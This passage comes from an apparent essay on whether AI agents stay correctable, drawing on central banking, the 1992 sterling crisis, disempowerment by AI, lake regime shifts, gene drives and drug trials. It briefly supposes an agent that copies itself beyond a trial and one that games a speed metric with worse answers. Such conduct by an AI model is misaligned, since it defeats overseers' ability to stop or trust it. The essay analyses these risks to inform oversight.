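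The Fed predicted its own behaviour almost as badly as it predicted prices, because it rightly changed course as the data came in. The Bank of England raised Bank Rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, and British inflation returned to 2% in May 2024.

It is unclear how much of the fall the higher rates caused. Multiplying Burr and Willems's range by the five-point rise suggests that the rise lowered British prices by 1.5% to 5% in total over several years. Enzinger and colleagues' average corrected figure gives less than 1%. Yet annual inflation fell by nine points in nineteen months, so much of the fall must have had other causes, notably that energy prices stopped rising. In this respect, inflation resembled the temperature difference between the two tanks of water, which shrank on its own although nobody could control it.

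The multiplication may understate the central banks' effect. It uses the effects of surprise rate changes, whereas people had learned to expect central banks to respond to inflation. Burr and Willems credit the rate rises with keeping inflation expectations close to 2%. Bobasu and colleagues find that higher rates may also have reduced inflation more than usual in 2022 and 2023, because firms change prices more often when inflation is high. The euro area avoided a recession.

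The Fed is still trying to bring inflation down to its 2% target. According to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026), it raised rates in September 2026 for the first time in three years and then held them at 3.75–4% in October. Inflation was well above the target, as Rainey (2026) reports in *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*, and two of the twelve voters wanted another rise. All twelve had the same data, so partial control of an economy evidently leaves room for experts to disagree about whether to change rates and in which direction.

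### People who respond to the controller

People, unlike the air that a thermostat heats, can learn the policies meant to control them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this undermines predictions based on past behaviour. Suppose a bakery hires more staff whenever the price of bread rises, because it takes the rise as a sign that customers want more bread. In data from such firms, inflation will go with low unemployment. But if the government then creates inflation on purpose to increase employment, bakers will notice that flour and wages are going up as well, and stop hiring. The relationship in the data was real, but it held only while the government did not use it to raise employment. American policymakers of the 1960s and 1970s believed that they could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, but in the mid-1970s both rose together.

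Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. British researchers had found a stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held. After 1971, the Bank relied on this relationship when it removed limits on lending, and the money supply grew much faster than the researchers' equations predicted.

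From 1973 the Bank of England penalized British banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. To avoid the penalty, banks guaranteed loans that their customers made directly to one another. Companies still got credit, but it no longer showed up in bank deposits, so deposit growth became a less reliable proxy for credit in the whole economy.

### The attack on sterling

The banks wanted to avoid a penalty, whereas the speculators of 1992 stood to profit if the British government failed to defend the pound. Britain had joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1990 and promised to keep the pound above about 2.78 German marks. By 1992 Britain was in recession, which called for low interest rates, but German rates were high, so defending the pound required high British rates. Tinbergen's rule would predict this conflict.

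A fund that expected the pound to fall could borrow £100 million and sell it for 278 million marks. If the pound then fell to 2.50 marks, the fund could buy back £100 million for 250 million marks, repay the loan and keep 28 million. If the pound held, the fund lost little more than the interest on the loan, which was about 0.3% a week even at 15% a year. The possible gain was 11%, so the bet was attractive to anyone who thought the chance of a devaluation that week was more than about 3%. Each sale also made a devaluation more likely, because the Bank of England had to buy the pounds with a limited stock of foreign currency.

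On 16 September the government raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% and announced a rise to 15% for the next day. Traders kept selling, perhaps because they doubted that a government would keep imposing such rates on homeowners during a recession. Britain left the mechanism that evening. The Treasury later estimated its loss at £3.3 billion, and George Soros's fund made about $1 billion.

So adversarial optimization already occurs in economies, and its presence in AI agents would not by itself make the economy a bad comparison. A more important difference is that the speculators left the government able to choose another policy, which people fear an AI agent might not do. The government gave up its exchange-rate target, adopted an inflation target and cut interest rates to 6% by January 1993, and the economy recovered. The speculators had no reason to stop any of this once they had taken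 their profits.

### Predicting patterns and limiting damage

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought failures of prediction like those of 2021 were unavoidable. In a 1964 essay, he argued that people can predict only patterns in a sufficiently complex system, not particular events. For example, the blog post *The Complexity Argument for Capitalism* (Computational Complexity, 2025) describes how rent control can lead landlords to neglect repairs and build less. An economist could predict a housing shortage from this, but not that the post's author would end up living 13 miles from Berkeley.

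The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes how the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies Hayek's argument to AI. In one competition, 160 teams used machine learning and years of detailed data to predict what would happen to individual families, but their models did only slightly better than chance. Sunstein thinks AI will not make central planning possible, although he allows that it might give accurate ranges of probability. Such ranges are useful because a central bank that knows inflation will probably be between 1% and 4% can prepare for both ends of that range.

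Hayek saw a role for government. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he compared the good policymaker to a gardener, who provides the right conditions for plants but does not shape each one as a craftsman would. Modern economies also have several institutions that limit the damage from failures nobody predicted.

Deposit insurance removes insured savers' reason to join a bank run. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so even a sound bank fails if all its depositors want their money on the same day. Each depositor who fears a run has a reason to withdraw before the others. After thousands of American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, the government began to insure deposits. It now covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. When customers of the British bank Northern Rock queued to withdraw their money in 2007, insurance covered the first £2,000 in full and only 90% of the next £33,000.

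A central bank can also act as a lender of last resort by lending to a sound bank that has run out of cash and taking the bank's loans or bonds as security. Bankruptcy law deals with firms that are not sound. It stops creditors from racing to seize a firm's assets and lets a court sell the firm, give it time to reorganize or divide what is left of it. The owners usually lose no more than they invested.

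These institutions make it possible to correct failures without knowing in advance which bank or firm will fail. But insured depositors have little reason to avoid a reckless bank, so governments supervise the banks they insure.

### Why an uncontrolled economy has served people

Steering and safety nets help explain why economies do not collapse more often, but they do not fully explain why economies produce what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that economies have done so largely because they depended on people.

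Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and that workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. A café serves coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because some employer needs their work. States also depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers, officials and voluntary compliance with the law, since no government has enough police to force everyone to obey. Even a dictator needs his guards to stay loyal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence on citizens encouraged states to educate them and give them political rights.

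Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' dependence on people matters more than deliberate influence, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and is harder to see because it has never been absent. If AI did most work more cheaply than people could, firms would need fewer employees and earn less of their revenue from wage earners. A government that taxed AI companies would have less to lose from an unhappy or uneducated population, and automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

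This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because competition could push firms and governments to replace people or fall behind rivals that did. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but have little say in what the economy does. In the worse one, people cannot afford land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

Governments could tax the profits and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that people who once had bargaining power with both their employer and their government would then depend on the government alone, at a time when it needed them less.

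If this account is right, the economy argument has a serious gap. People have tolerated an economy that nobody controls under a condition that AI might remove, so the economy's past record would be poor evidence about an economy run by AI, and even about the economy itself.

### Resource-rich states

Some governments already get most of their money without much help from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can use it to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Observatory's *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* claims that, historically, rulers who needed taxes had to bargain for them, and taxpayers gained a voice in return.

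Statistical studies support this only in part. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and religion. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that an effect does appear from the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began keeping most of the revenue.

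Foreign aid is another source of money that does not depend on citizens. Moore (1998), in *Death Without Taxes*, concluded that high dependence on aid had become a problem in some countries when combined with other circumstances, including an already weak state. Norway's history fits this. It was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. It also kept taxing its citizens heavily and put most of the oil revenue into a public fund.

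These cases suggest that institutions built while a government needed its citizens can outlast some of that need. They cannot show whether the institutions would survive full automation, because every oil state still relies on human soldiers and officials. The Norwegian government also needs its citizens to work as nurses, teachers and engineers.

A more basic difficulty with the theory is that being needed has often failed to protect people. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers and treated them with great brutality. Rich democracies, by contrast, spend heavily on pensioners and on people too disabled to work. The position of pensioners suggests that legal and political rights matter apart from economic usefulness, and critics of Kulveit and colleagues rely on those rights. It does not prove that a whole population could do without economic usefulness, because pensioners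 have votes, property and working relatives who care about them.

### Ownership, voting and law

In an interview recorded in August 2025, Rob Wiblin put the ownership objection to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. The objection is that if people own all the AI systems, they will receive the profits and become richer and arguably more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that owners can keep their titles and still lose their position. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others. Absolute kings became figureheads.

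These examples are weaker than they look because the aristocrats lost ground to other people, who could found companies, demand the vote and tax inherited land. No law currently allows an AI system to do any of these things on its own account. Duvenaud himself calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and accepts that people might keep collecting an income indefinitely. The objection has a simpler problem, which is that ownership is very unequal. The richest tenth of American households own about nine tenths of the shares held by households, so profits could go to people and still not reach most of them.

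Voters could correct this by redistributing the profits. Duvenaud doubts that they would succeed, because competition with other countries would force any party in power to adopt AI and restrict protest. Wiblin pointed out that people without jobs would have more time than ever to make trouble. Duvenaud agreed, and said that governments would crack down on them for that reason. That may happen in some countries. However, international competition has not stopped rich democracies from spending about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other benefits, so it evidently leaves governments some freedom.

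Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) for leaving out conflict, which can act as corrective feedback. He observes that the feedback described in the paper only makes matters worse, as when companies use their profits to weaken regulation and then make larger profits. People have also organized against technologies they disliked, and he expects AI to provoke resistance long before it replaces everyone.

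This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. But people who resist need leverage, and much of it comes from being needed. A strike by dockworkers closes a port only if the port cannot run without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, resistance would work best early, while employers and governments still depended on the people resisting.

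Laws could preserve some of that dependence. For example, a country could require human judges and police officers, or forbid AI systems to own property. Such rules would need no new technology and would keep people in positions where they could refuse orders. They would also make some services slower and more expensive, which would put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals did not adopt the same rules.

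## Evidence from ecosystem management

Unlike an economy, which needs workers and customers, a forest or a lake would continue to exist without people. Managers cannot bargain with an ecosystem, so they change the conditions it depends on, such as how much pollution enters it or how many animals people take. They have sometimes got better results by giving up some direct control.

### How putting out fires led to larger fires

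Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, use the term "command and control" for an agency's attempt to hold down a single troublesome variable. This approach assumes that the problem is clearly bounded, fairly simple and roughly linear. It often succeeds at first, but Holling and Meffe argue that it also reduces the natural variation that kept the ecosystem resilient, so the next shock does more damage.

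American fire policy followed this pattern. In 1935 the US Forest Service aimed to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. In the dry pine forests of the West, small fires had regularly burned the undergrowth and left most of the big trees alive. Under this policy, crews put out most of these fires, and dead branches and young trees accumulated.

Suppose a forest gains one tonne of fuel per hectare each year, and lightning starts a fire every ten years. If the fires burn freely, each consumes 10 tonnes per hectare. If crews put out four in a row and the fifth escapes, it consumes 50. The heat from each metre of a fire's front is proportional to the fuel it burns and the speed at which it advances. At 1.2 metres a minute, 10 tonnes per hectare gives about 360 kilowatts per metre, roughly the most that crews with hand tools can attack directly. At the same speed, 50 tonnes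 gives 1,800, about the limit for bulldozers and fire engines, so the fires that escape do the most harm.

Fire suppression only partly explains recent large fires, because hotter and drier weather has also contributed. Suppression matters less in places such as Yellowstone, where much of the forest burned rarely but severely long before anyone fought fires there.

Holling and Meffe did not think further regulation could solve the problem. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. Forest agencies now let some wildfires burn and deliberately set other fires in mild weather. They control fewer individual fires to limit the total damage.

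Evidence from ecosystem management counts against tight control only where small failures make large ones less likely. A small fire does this by burning fuel that would otherwise build up. A minor failure by an AI agent doesn't remove a comparable source of risk, so tolerating it helps only if developers learn from it and correct the agent.

### Why a polluted lake may not recover

Rain washes phosphorus from farmland into lakes, where it feeds algae. A shallow lake can stay clear for years as phosphorus arrives and then turn green quite suddenly. Ecologists call an abrupt and lasting change of this kind a regime shift. The standard model, as Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2025), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, present it, is

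d*x*/d*t* = *u* − *bx* + *x*²/(*x*² + 1)

Here *x* is the amount of phosphorus in the water and *u* is the amount that enters from the surrounding land per unit of time. The term *bx* is the phosphorus that leaves by flowing out or settling into the mud. The last term is what the mud releases back into the water. It is tiny in a clear lake, grows steeply as *x* rises and then levels off at 1. The review *Network resilience* (2020) gives a more general version of the equation and names desertification as another such shift.

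When *b* = 0.52 and *u* rises slowly from zero, the lake stays clear until *u* reaches 0.0735, where *x* is 0.31. Beyond that point, phosphorus enters the water from the mud and the land faster than it leaves, and *x* climbs to about 1.44. The mud then releases about nine times as much phosphorus as the land supplies.

If farmers then reduce their pollution to slightly below 0.0735, the lake stays green because most of its phosphorus no longer comes from them. Even at *u* = 0.05, it can settle at *x* = 1.31, although a lake that had never turned would have *x* = 0.13 with the same pollution. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The water clears only when *u* falls below 0.0196, so farmers have to cut their pollution by nearly three quarters from the level at which the lake turned.

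The size of the cut needed depends on *b*. Above about 0.65 there is no hysteresis, and at 0.5 or below, even *u* = 0 will not clear the lake. Phosphorus that builds up in the mud lowers *b*. With the values that Cai and colleagues give for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, *b* is 0.60 when the density of phosphorus in the mud is 179 and 0.45 when it is 240. Increasing that density by a third can thus turn a lake that would recover after a modest cut into one that will not recover until the mud loses phosphorus. The soil around a lake holds phosphorus too. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter describes this kind of pollution as irreversible without substantial changes in how people manage soil.

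Lakes often have many polluters and no single controller. Cai and colleagues review models in which each polluter pursues its own interest. If all the polluters fix their plans in advance, the lake may end up clear or green, depending on its starting state. If they keep adjusting to the phosphorus level instead, they bring even a green lake back to the clear state for the same parameter values. The result is theoretical and other equilibria exist, but it suggests that feedback can matter more than having a single controller.

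### Warnings before a lake turns

A lake close to its threshold recovers slowly from disturbances such as storms. In the model above, the typical recovery time rises from 3.6 units when *u* is 0.05 to 10.4 when *u* is 0.07. The effects of successive disturbances then overlap, so measurements vary more and each one more closely resembles the one before it. A manager could watch for these signs without knowing where the threshold is.

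Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested this on a whole lake. The lake had many small fish that eat plankton and only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass bred. They left alone a neighbouring lake that bass already dominated, so that they could tell the effects of the added bass from those of the weather. By late summer 2010, small fish were about as scarce in the first lake as in the second.

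Sensors measured chlorophyll, a sign of algae, every five minutes. In 2009 and 2010, chlorophyll levels in the altered lake at times varied much more, and their recovery from disturbances slowed almost to a halt. These signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but the change was already under way by then. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether it could still be stopped.

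A later trial led by Michael Pace did test this. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes how the researchers gradually added nutrients to one lake until its warning indicators passed preset limits, and then stopped. They kept a second lake unenriched and went on enriching a third. Algae in the first lake soon declined to levels like those in the unenriched one, while the third had a large bloom. Samarrai (2017) reports in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. This is correctability in practice, but it depended on stopping the nutrients at once. Nobody can do that with phosphorus already in farm soil, and Pace thought it better to reduce nutrients from the start.

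Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues reported in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (2017) that five of six whole-lake enrichments produced blooms, and that warnings preceded all but one of the blooms. Warnings based on ordinary monitoring have been much less reliable. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues examined long records from nine lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) and found that most indicators did no better than chance, even with the data processing that favoured them. Only four of the 18 plankton records showed the kind of threshold described by the theory behind the indicators.

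Some shifts give no such warning even in theory. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, list cases in which a random shock pushes the system into a different state, or conditions change faster than the system can adjust. A warning can also come too late to use. Contamin and Ellison (2009) found that whether it comes in time depends largely on how quickly a lake responds to a change in management.

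The experiments succeeded under slow change, with constant measurement and an untouched lake for comparison. These indicators rely on gradual change, which is absent when a company replaces one AI model with a more capable one overnight.

### Northern cod

In 1968 fleets from several countries caught about 800,000 tonnes of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1977 and took charge of most of the stock. By 1988 it allowed a catch of 266,000 tonnes.

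Its scientists had overestimated the stock, partly because they estimated the number of fish from the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Cod gather in dense shoals, and crews with sonar kept finding the remaining shoals, so catch rates held up while the stock shrank. In 1989 the scientists revised their estimate, which implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The government feared job losses and allowed 235,000.

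In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery, at first for two years. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. The government later allowed some small fisheries but did not fully end the moratorium until 2024, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism*, a summary of Canadian reporting. Canada's fisheries department now considers the stock healthy and has raised quotas by 55%, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (June 2026). The new limit is 59,000 tonnes, less than a quarter of the 1988 figure.

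Part of the reported improvement came from a new model that the department adopted in 2023, which used older data and lowered the threshold for considering the stock critical. The fish have still recovered substantially, but only 34 years after the government used its strongest remedy.

Cod off Newfoundland's south coast have not recovered. The government closed that fishery in 1993 and reopened it in 1997. *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reports that the stock is now at its lowest recorded level. People could stop fishing both stocks at any time, but stopping did not guarantee that the fish would return. Correctability therefore requires more than a stop button when the damage lasts after people press it.

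### Policies as experiments

In the 1970s Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed adaptive management, which treats each intervention as an experiment. Managers state competing explanations, predict what each policy would do under each explanation, act, and measure the result. They may choose a policy partly for what they will learn from it. For example, fishery managers who set different quotas in two similar bays will learn more than if they used the same quota in both.

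The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set rules for hunting mallard ducks in this way since 1995. It began with four models, which differed on whether deaths from hunting add to natural deaths and on how strongly crowding limits breeding. After each year's count, the service gives more weight to the models that predicted it best. If two models start with equal weight and the count is three times as probable under one of them, their weights become 75% and 25%. The service then chooses rules that do well on the weighted average of the models, so it can act before it knows which model is right.

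Adaptive management programmes are rare. In 2013, Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer reviewed 1,336 articles on adaptive management and found only 61 that claimed to carry it out. These described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data to support them. Some agencies may have learned from experience without publishing, so the figures probably understate how much agencies learn. But agencies have strong reasons not to experiment. Monitoring is expensive, results can take decades, and setting a low quota as an experiment can put people out of work.

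AI developers have an advantage here, since they can give two versions of an agent to different groups of users and compare the results within days. They lose much of this advantage if they release an agent everywhere at once, because they have no comparison group equivalent to the reference lake.

### Cane toads

Adaptive management also assumes that managers can reverse a policy that turns out badly, which is usually impossible once they have released a species. In the 1920s Australia released a South American moth, *Cactoblastis*, after entomologists had checked that its caterpillars would not eat crops. The caterpillars cleared prickly pear cactus from vast areas of farmland. In 1935 the Queensland sugar industry tried to repeat this success by importing about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles damaging its cane.

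The industry bred the toads and released about 2,400 of their young that August without testing whether they would control the beetles. The toads failed to do so because the adult beetles fed high on plants, out of reach, and the grubs that ate the roots lived underground. The retired entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toads might become a pest, and the federal government briefly banned further releases but lifted the ban in 1936.

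The toads have since spread across more than a million square kilometres. They are poisonous at every stage of life, and populations of northern quolls, a cat-sized marsupial, and of large monitor lizards crashed where the toads arrived. Ben Phillips, Richard Shine and colleagues reported in 2006 that the invasion had sped up from about 10 kilometres a year to about 50, and that the toads at the front had longer legs. The fastest toads arrive first and breed with one another, so their offspring tend to be faster still.

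Conservationists can now limit some of the damage by feeding predators small toads, or toad meat laced with a chemical that causes nausea, so that the animals learn to avoid the large, deadly ones. But conservationists cannot remove the toads from the continent. Australia has since adopted much stricter rules that require scientists to test a proposed control species on native plants or animals before the government approves its release.

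### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than its usual share of offspring. An animal that inherits a gene from only one parent normally passes it to half of its young. An engineered drive contains instructions for cutting the matching chromosome at the same place. The cell often repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so the animal passes the drive to nearly all of its young. A drive could spread a gene that blocks malaria through wild mosquitoes, or reduce the mosquito population by spreading a gene that makes females sterile.

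If *q* is the share of chromosomes that carry the drive and *c* is the chance that copying succeeds, the share in the next generation is

*q*′ = *q*[1 + *c*(1 − *q*)]

provided that mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm. An ordinary gene has *c* = 0 and stays at the same frequency. With *c* = 1, a drive that starts at 1% almost doubles in each early generation, reaches 72% after seven generations and exceeds 99% after nine. Mosquitoes can go through that many generations in a year.

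A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. If carriers leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring, a rare drive still increases as long as (1 + *c*)(1 − *s*) is greater than 1. With *c* = 0.9 and 40% fewer offspring, this is 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14, so the drive grows by 14% per generation.

In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues put a gene drive that sterilizes females into caged populations of malaria mosquitoes. It spread to every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed. Wild populations are harder to change, because some mosquitoes may have or acquire a mutation that prevents the drive from cutting their DNA. Charleston Noble and colleagues modelled such resistance, also in 2018, and found that it would often stop a drive from spreading to the whole population. But even the least effective drives then known were likely to invade, and a small release could spread to other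 populations that exchanged very few animals with the first.

Self-spreading gene drives undermine the usual way of testing a new organism. The World Health Organization recommends moving from the laboratory to small, confined field trials and then to larger releases, but a small field trial of such a drive might turn into a full release. Kevin Esvelt, one of Noble's co-authors and an early proponent of the technology, concluded that developing a standard self-spreading drive for conservation would be like creating a highly invasive species.

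Researchers have responded by testing parts of the technology separately. In 2019 the research group Target Malaria released sterile modified male mosquitoes without a drive in Burkina Faso. Other researchers have split a drive into components that can spread only when they occur together. In December 2025 a team in Tanzania reported that mosquitoes with one such component suppressed malaria parasites taken from local patients. These designs are safer to test, but a drive that dies out needs repeated releases, which removes some of the advantage of a drive that spreads by itself.

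Governments have been cautious even about modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. In August 2025, days after Target Malaria released another such strain in Burkina Faso, the government ordered it to stop all its work in the country. That October, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species and adopted a policy of judging each case separately. In 2018, the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity had asked governments to assess the risks of each gene drive before any release. The parties adopted new decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment for modified organisms in October 2026, according to the convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

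People have always lived with wild mosquitoes that nobody controls, but regulators do not accept this as a reason to approve modified ones, and supporters of gene drives seldom argue that they should. Supporters usually argue that regulators should count the deaths that delay would allow, since malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. Regulators have to weigh that argument against the risks of a particular drive, but it could justify a release even if nobody could fully control the result.

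The comparison with AI depends on whether an AI system can spread. An agent that runs only on its developer's servers is more like a sterile mosquito, because the developer can stop every copy. If an agent could copy itself to other people's computers and keep running there, a limited trial might not stay limited.

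## Evidence from medicine

A drug, unlike a gene drive, does not spread to people who never took it, so researchers can test it on a few patients before doctors give it to many. This is partly why medicine can use treatments that nobody fully understands. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since 1846, but researchers still disagree about how these drugs remove consciousness. Many of them strengthen the brain's main inhibitory signal, but ketamine works mostly by blocking an excitatory one. Doctors have also used lithium to steady the moods of people with bipolar disorder for more than half a century, without an agreed explanation of how it works.

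Doctors make up for the missing explanation by monitoring patients and adjusting or stopping treatment as needed. An anaesthetist watches the patient's oxygen, breathing and blood pressure and adjusts the dose from minute to minute. Lithium's effective dose is not far below its toxic dose. Doctors usually aim for 0.6 to 0.8 millimoles per litre of blood, and levels above about 1.5 are often toxic. They therefore test the patient's blood weekly until the level is stable, then every few months.

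### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

From 1957 a West German company sold thalidomide as a sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug because the safety data were poor. But companies could still hand out unapproved drugs for research with little supervision, and about 20,000 American patients took thalidomide this way. The FDA linked birth defects in 17 American children to the drug.

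Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies by qualified experts, and to report serious side effects once the drug was on sale. Participants in trials had to give informed consent. A new drug also needed the FDA's explicit approval, whereas previously it could go on sale if the agency did not object in time.

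Proof of effectiveness became the most influential of these requirements. Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting a drug bill before the thalidomide disaster, and the disaster won it the votes. This fits Danzig's observation that methods of control often follow catastrophes, but requiring proof of effectiveness would not have prevented this one, because thalidomide was an effective sedative.

Thalidomide later returned as a treatment for a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it in 1998, 12 years before researchers identified the protein through which it harms embryos. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Regulators could permit the drug without knowing the mechanism because they knew it was dangerous in pregnancy and could keep it away from pregnant patients.

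### London's argument for unexplained AI

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicine's record to defend AI systems that nobody can explain. Structural engineers can justify a bridge by calculating the load on each part, but London holds that this works only because they know the relevant causes almost completely. Doctors lack such complete knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and plausible theories have often misled them. For example, surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not.

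London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, testing is a better basis for trust than explanation. If an opaque system diagnoses a disease more accurately than a transparent one, a rule that favours the transparent one will harm patients. London still supports close regulation, in which regulators would approve each system only for specific tasks, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions. Developers would compare each system with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

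A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The ranking was accurate under existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. London takes this as a reason to test a system for the exact decision it will support. The case also supports transparency, because researchers discovered the pattern by reading the rules of a simpler model trained on the same data.

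*“Just” accuracy?* objects that fair allocation of scarce care requires explanations as well as accuracy. If a hospital refuses a patient an intensive-care bed, she may want to know whether the reason was her prognosis or her postcode, and she cannot learn this from a system's average accuracy.

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises physicians against straightforward reliance on opaque AI, and treats London's comparison of such AI with lithium as the best objection to that advice. The comparison is weak in one respect, because every lithium tablet contains the same substance, whereas a diagnostic system gives a different answer for each patient. Good average accuracy gives the doctor little idea which answers to doubt. Lithium also fails some patients for unknown reasons, but their doctors can usually see this within months, while a missed tumour may stay hidden for years.

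A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. The case would apply to an AI agent that changed prescriptions by itself, but not to a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to check.

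### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

London's standard works only if the test measures what patients care about. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths, using heart rhythm as a proxy for survival.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the proxy was reliable. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Their 1991 report covers 1,498 patients who were assigned to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. According to NEJM Journal Watch, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for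 every 21 patients treated. The researchers had stopped both drugs in 1989 and could not explain the deaths.

Ordinary monitoring would probably have missed this harm, because detecting it required comparing deaths between the two groups. The drugs had improved each patient's heart rhythm, and nonfatal complications were equally common in both. A doctor with 21 such patients might have seen two die instead of one, and would have had no reason to blame the drug.

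The proxy failed here without any adversarial optimization, since encainide has no goals. The same can happen with AI. An agent may close customers' complaints faster by giving worse answers, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and a company that measures only speed will think the agent has improved.

### TGN1412

Someone still has to take a new drug first. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that six men received the drug and two received salt water, in infusions ten minutes apart. The first severe headaches came 50 minutes or more after a dose. By then, six of the eight infusions had begun.

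Within 16 hours, all six men who had received the antibody drug were in intensive care, or on their way there, with failing lungs and kidneys. They all survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. Their dose was about one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. Later research suggested that monkeys were a poor guide because some of their T cells lack the receptor that the drug activates.

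According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), an expert's letter on behalf of the drug's developer had mentioned the risk of such an immune reaction and called it low. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the short intervals between doses. If the researchers had waited a day after the first active dose, they would have harmed one man instead of six. The society recommended that every trial protocol justify the interval between doses.

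The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) now calls for researchers to give each new dose to one person first, with at most one other person given a placebo at the same time. They then wait and review the results before treating the rest of the group. In trials on healthy volunteers, researchers must stop dosing after one serious reaction to the drug.

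A pause is useful only if people act on what they learn. In a 2016 trial in Rennes, France, a volunteer fell ill one evening after several daily doses, and the others in his group received another dose the next morning. He died, and several of the others needed hospital treatment.

Developers of AI agents could copy staged exposure quite easily by giving a new agent to one office before giving it to a thousand. How long they should wait before the wider release depends on how long the agent's mistakes take to appear. A fault may show up within an hour if the agent deletes files, but may take years if it advises on pensions.

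### Harms found after approval

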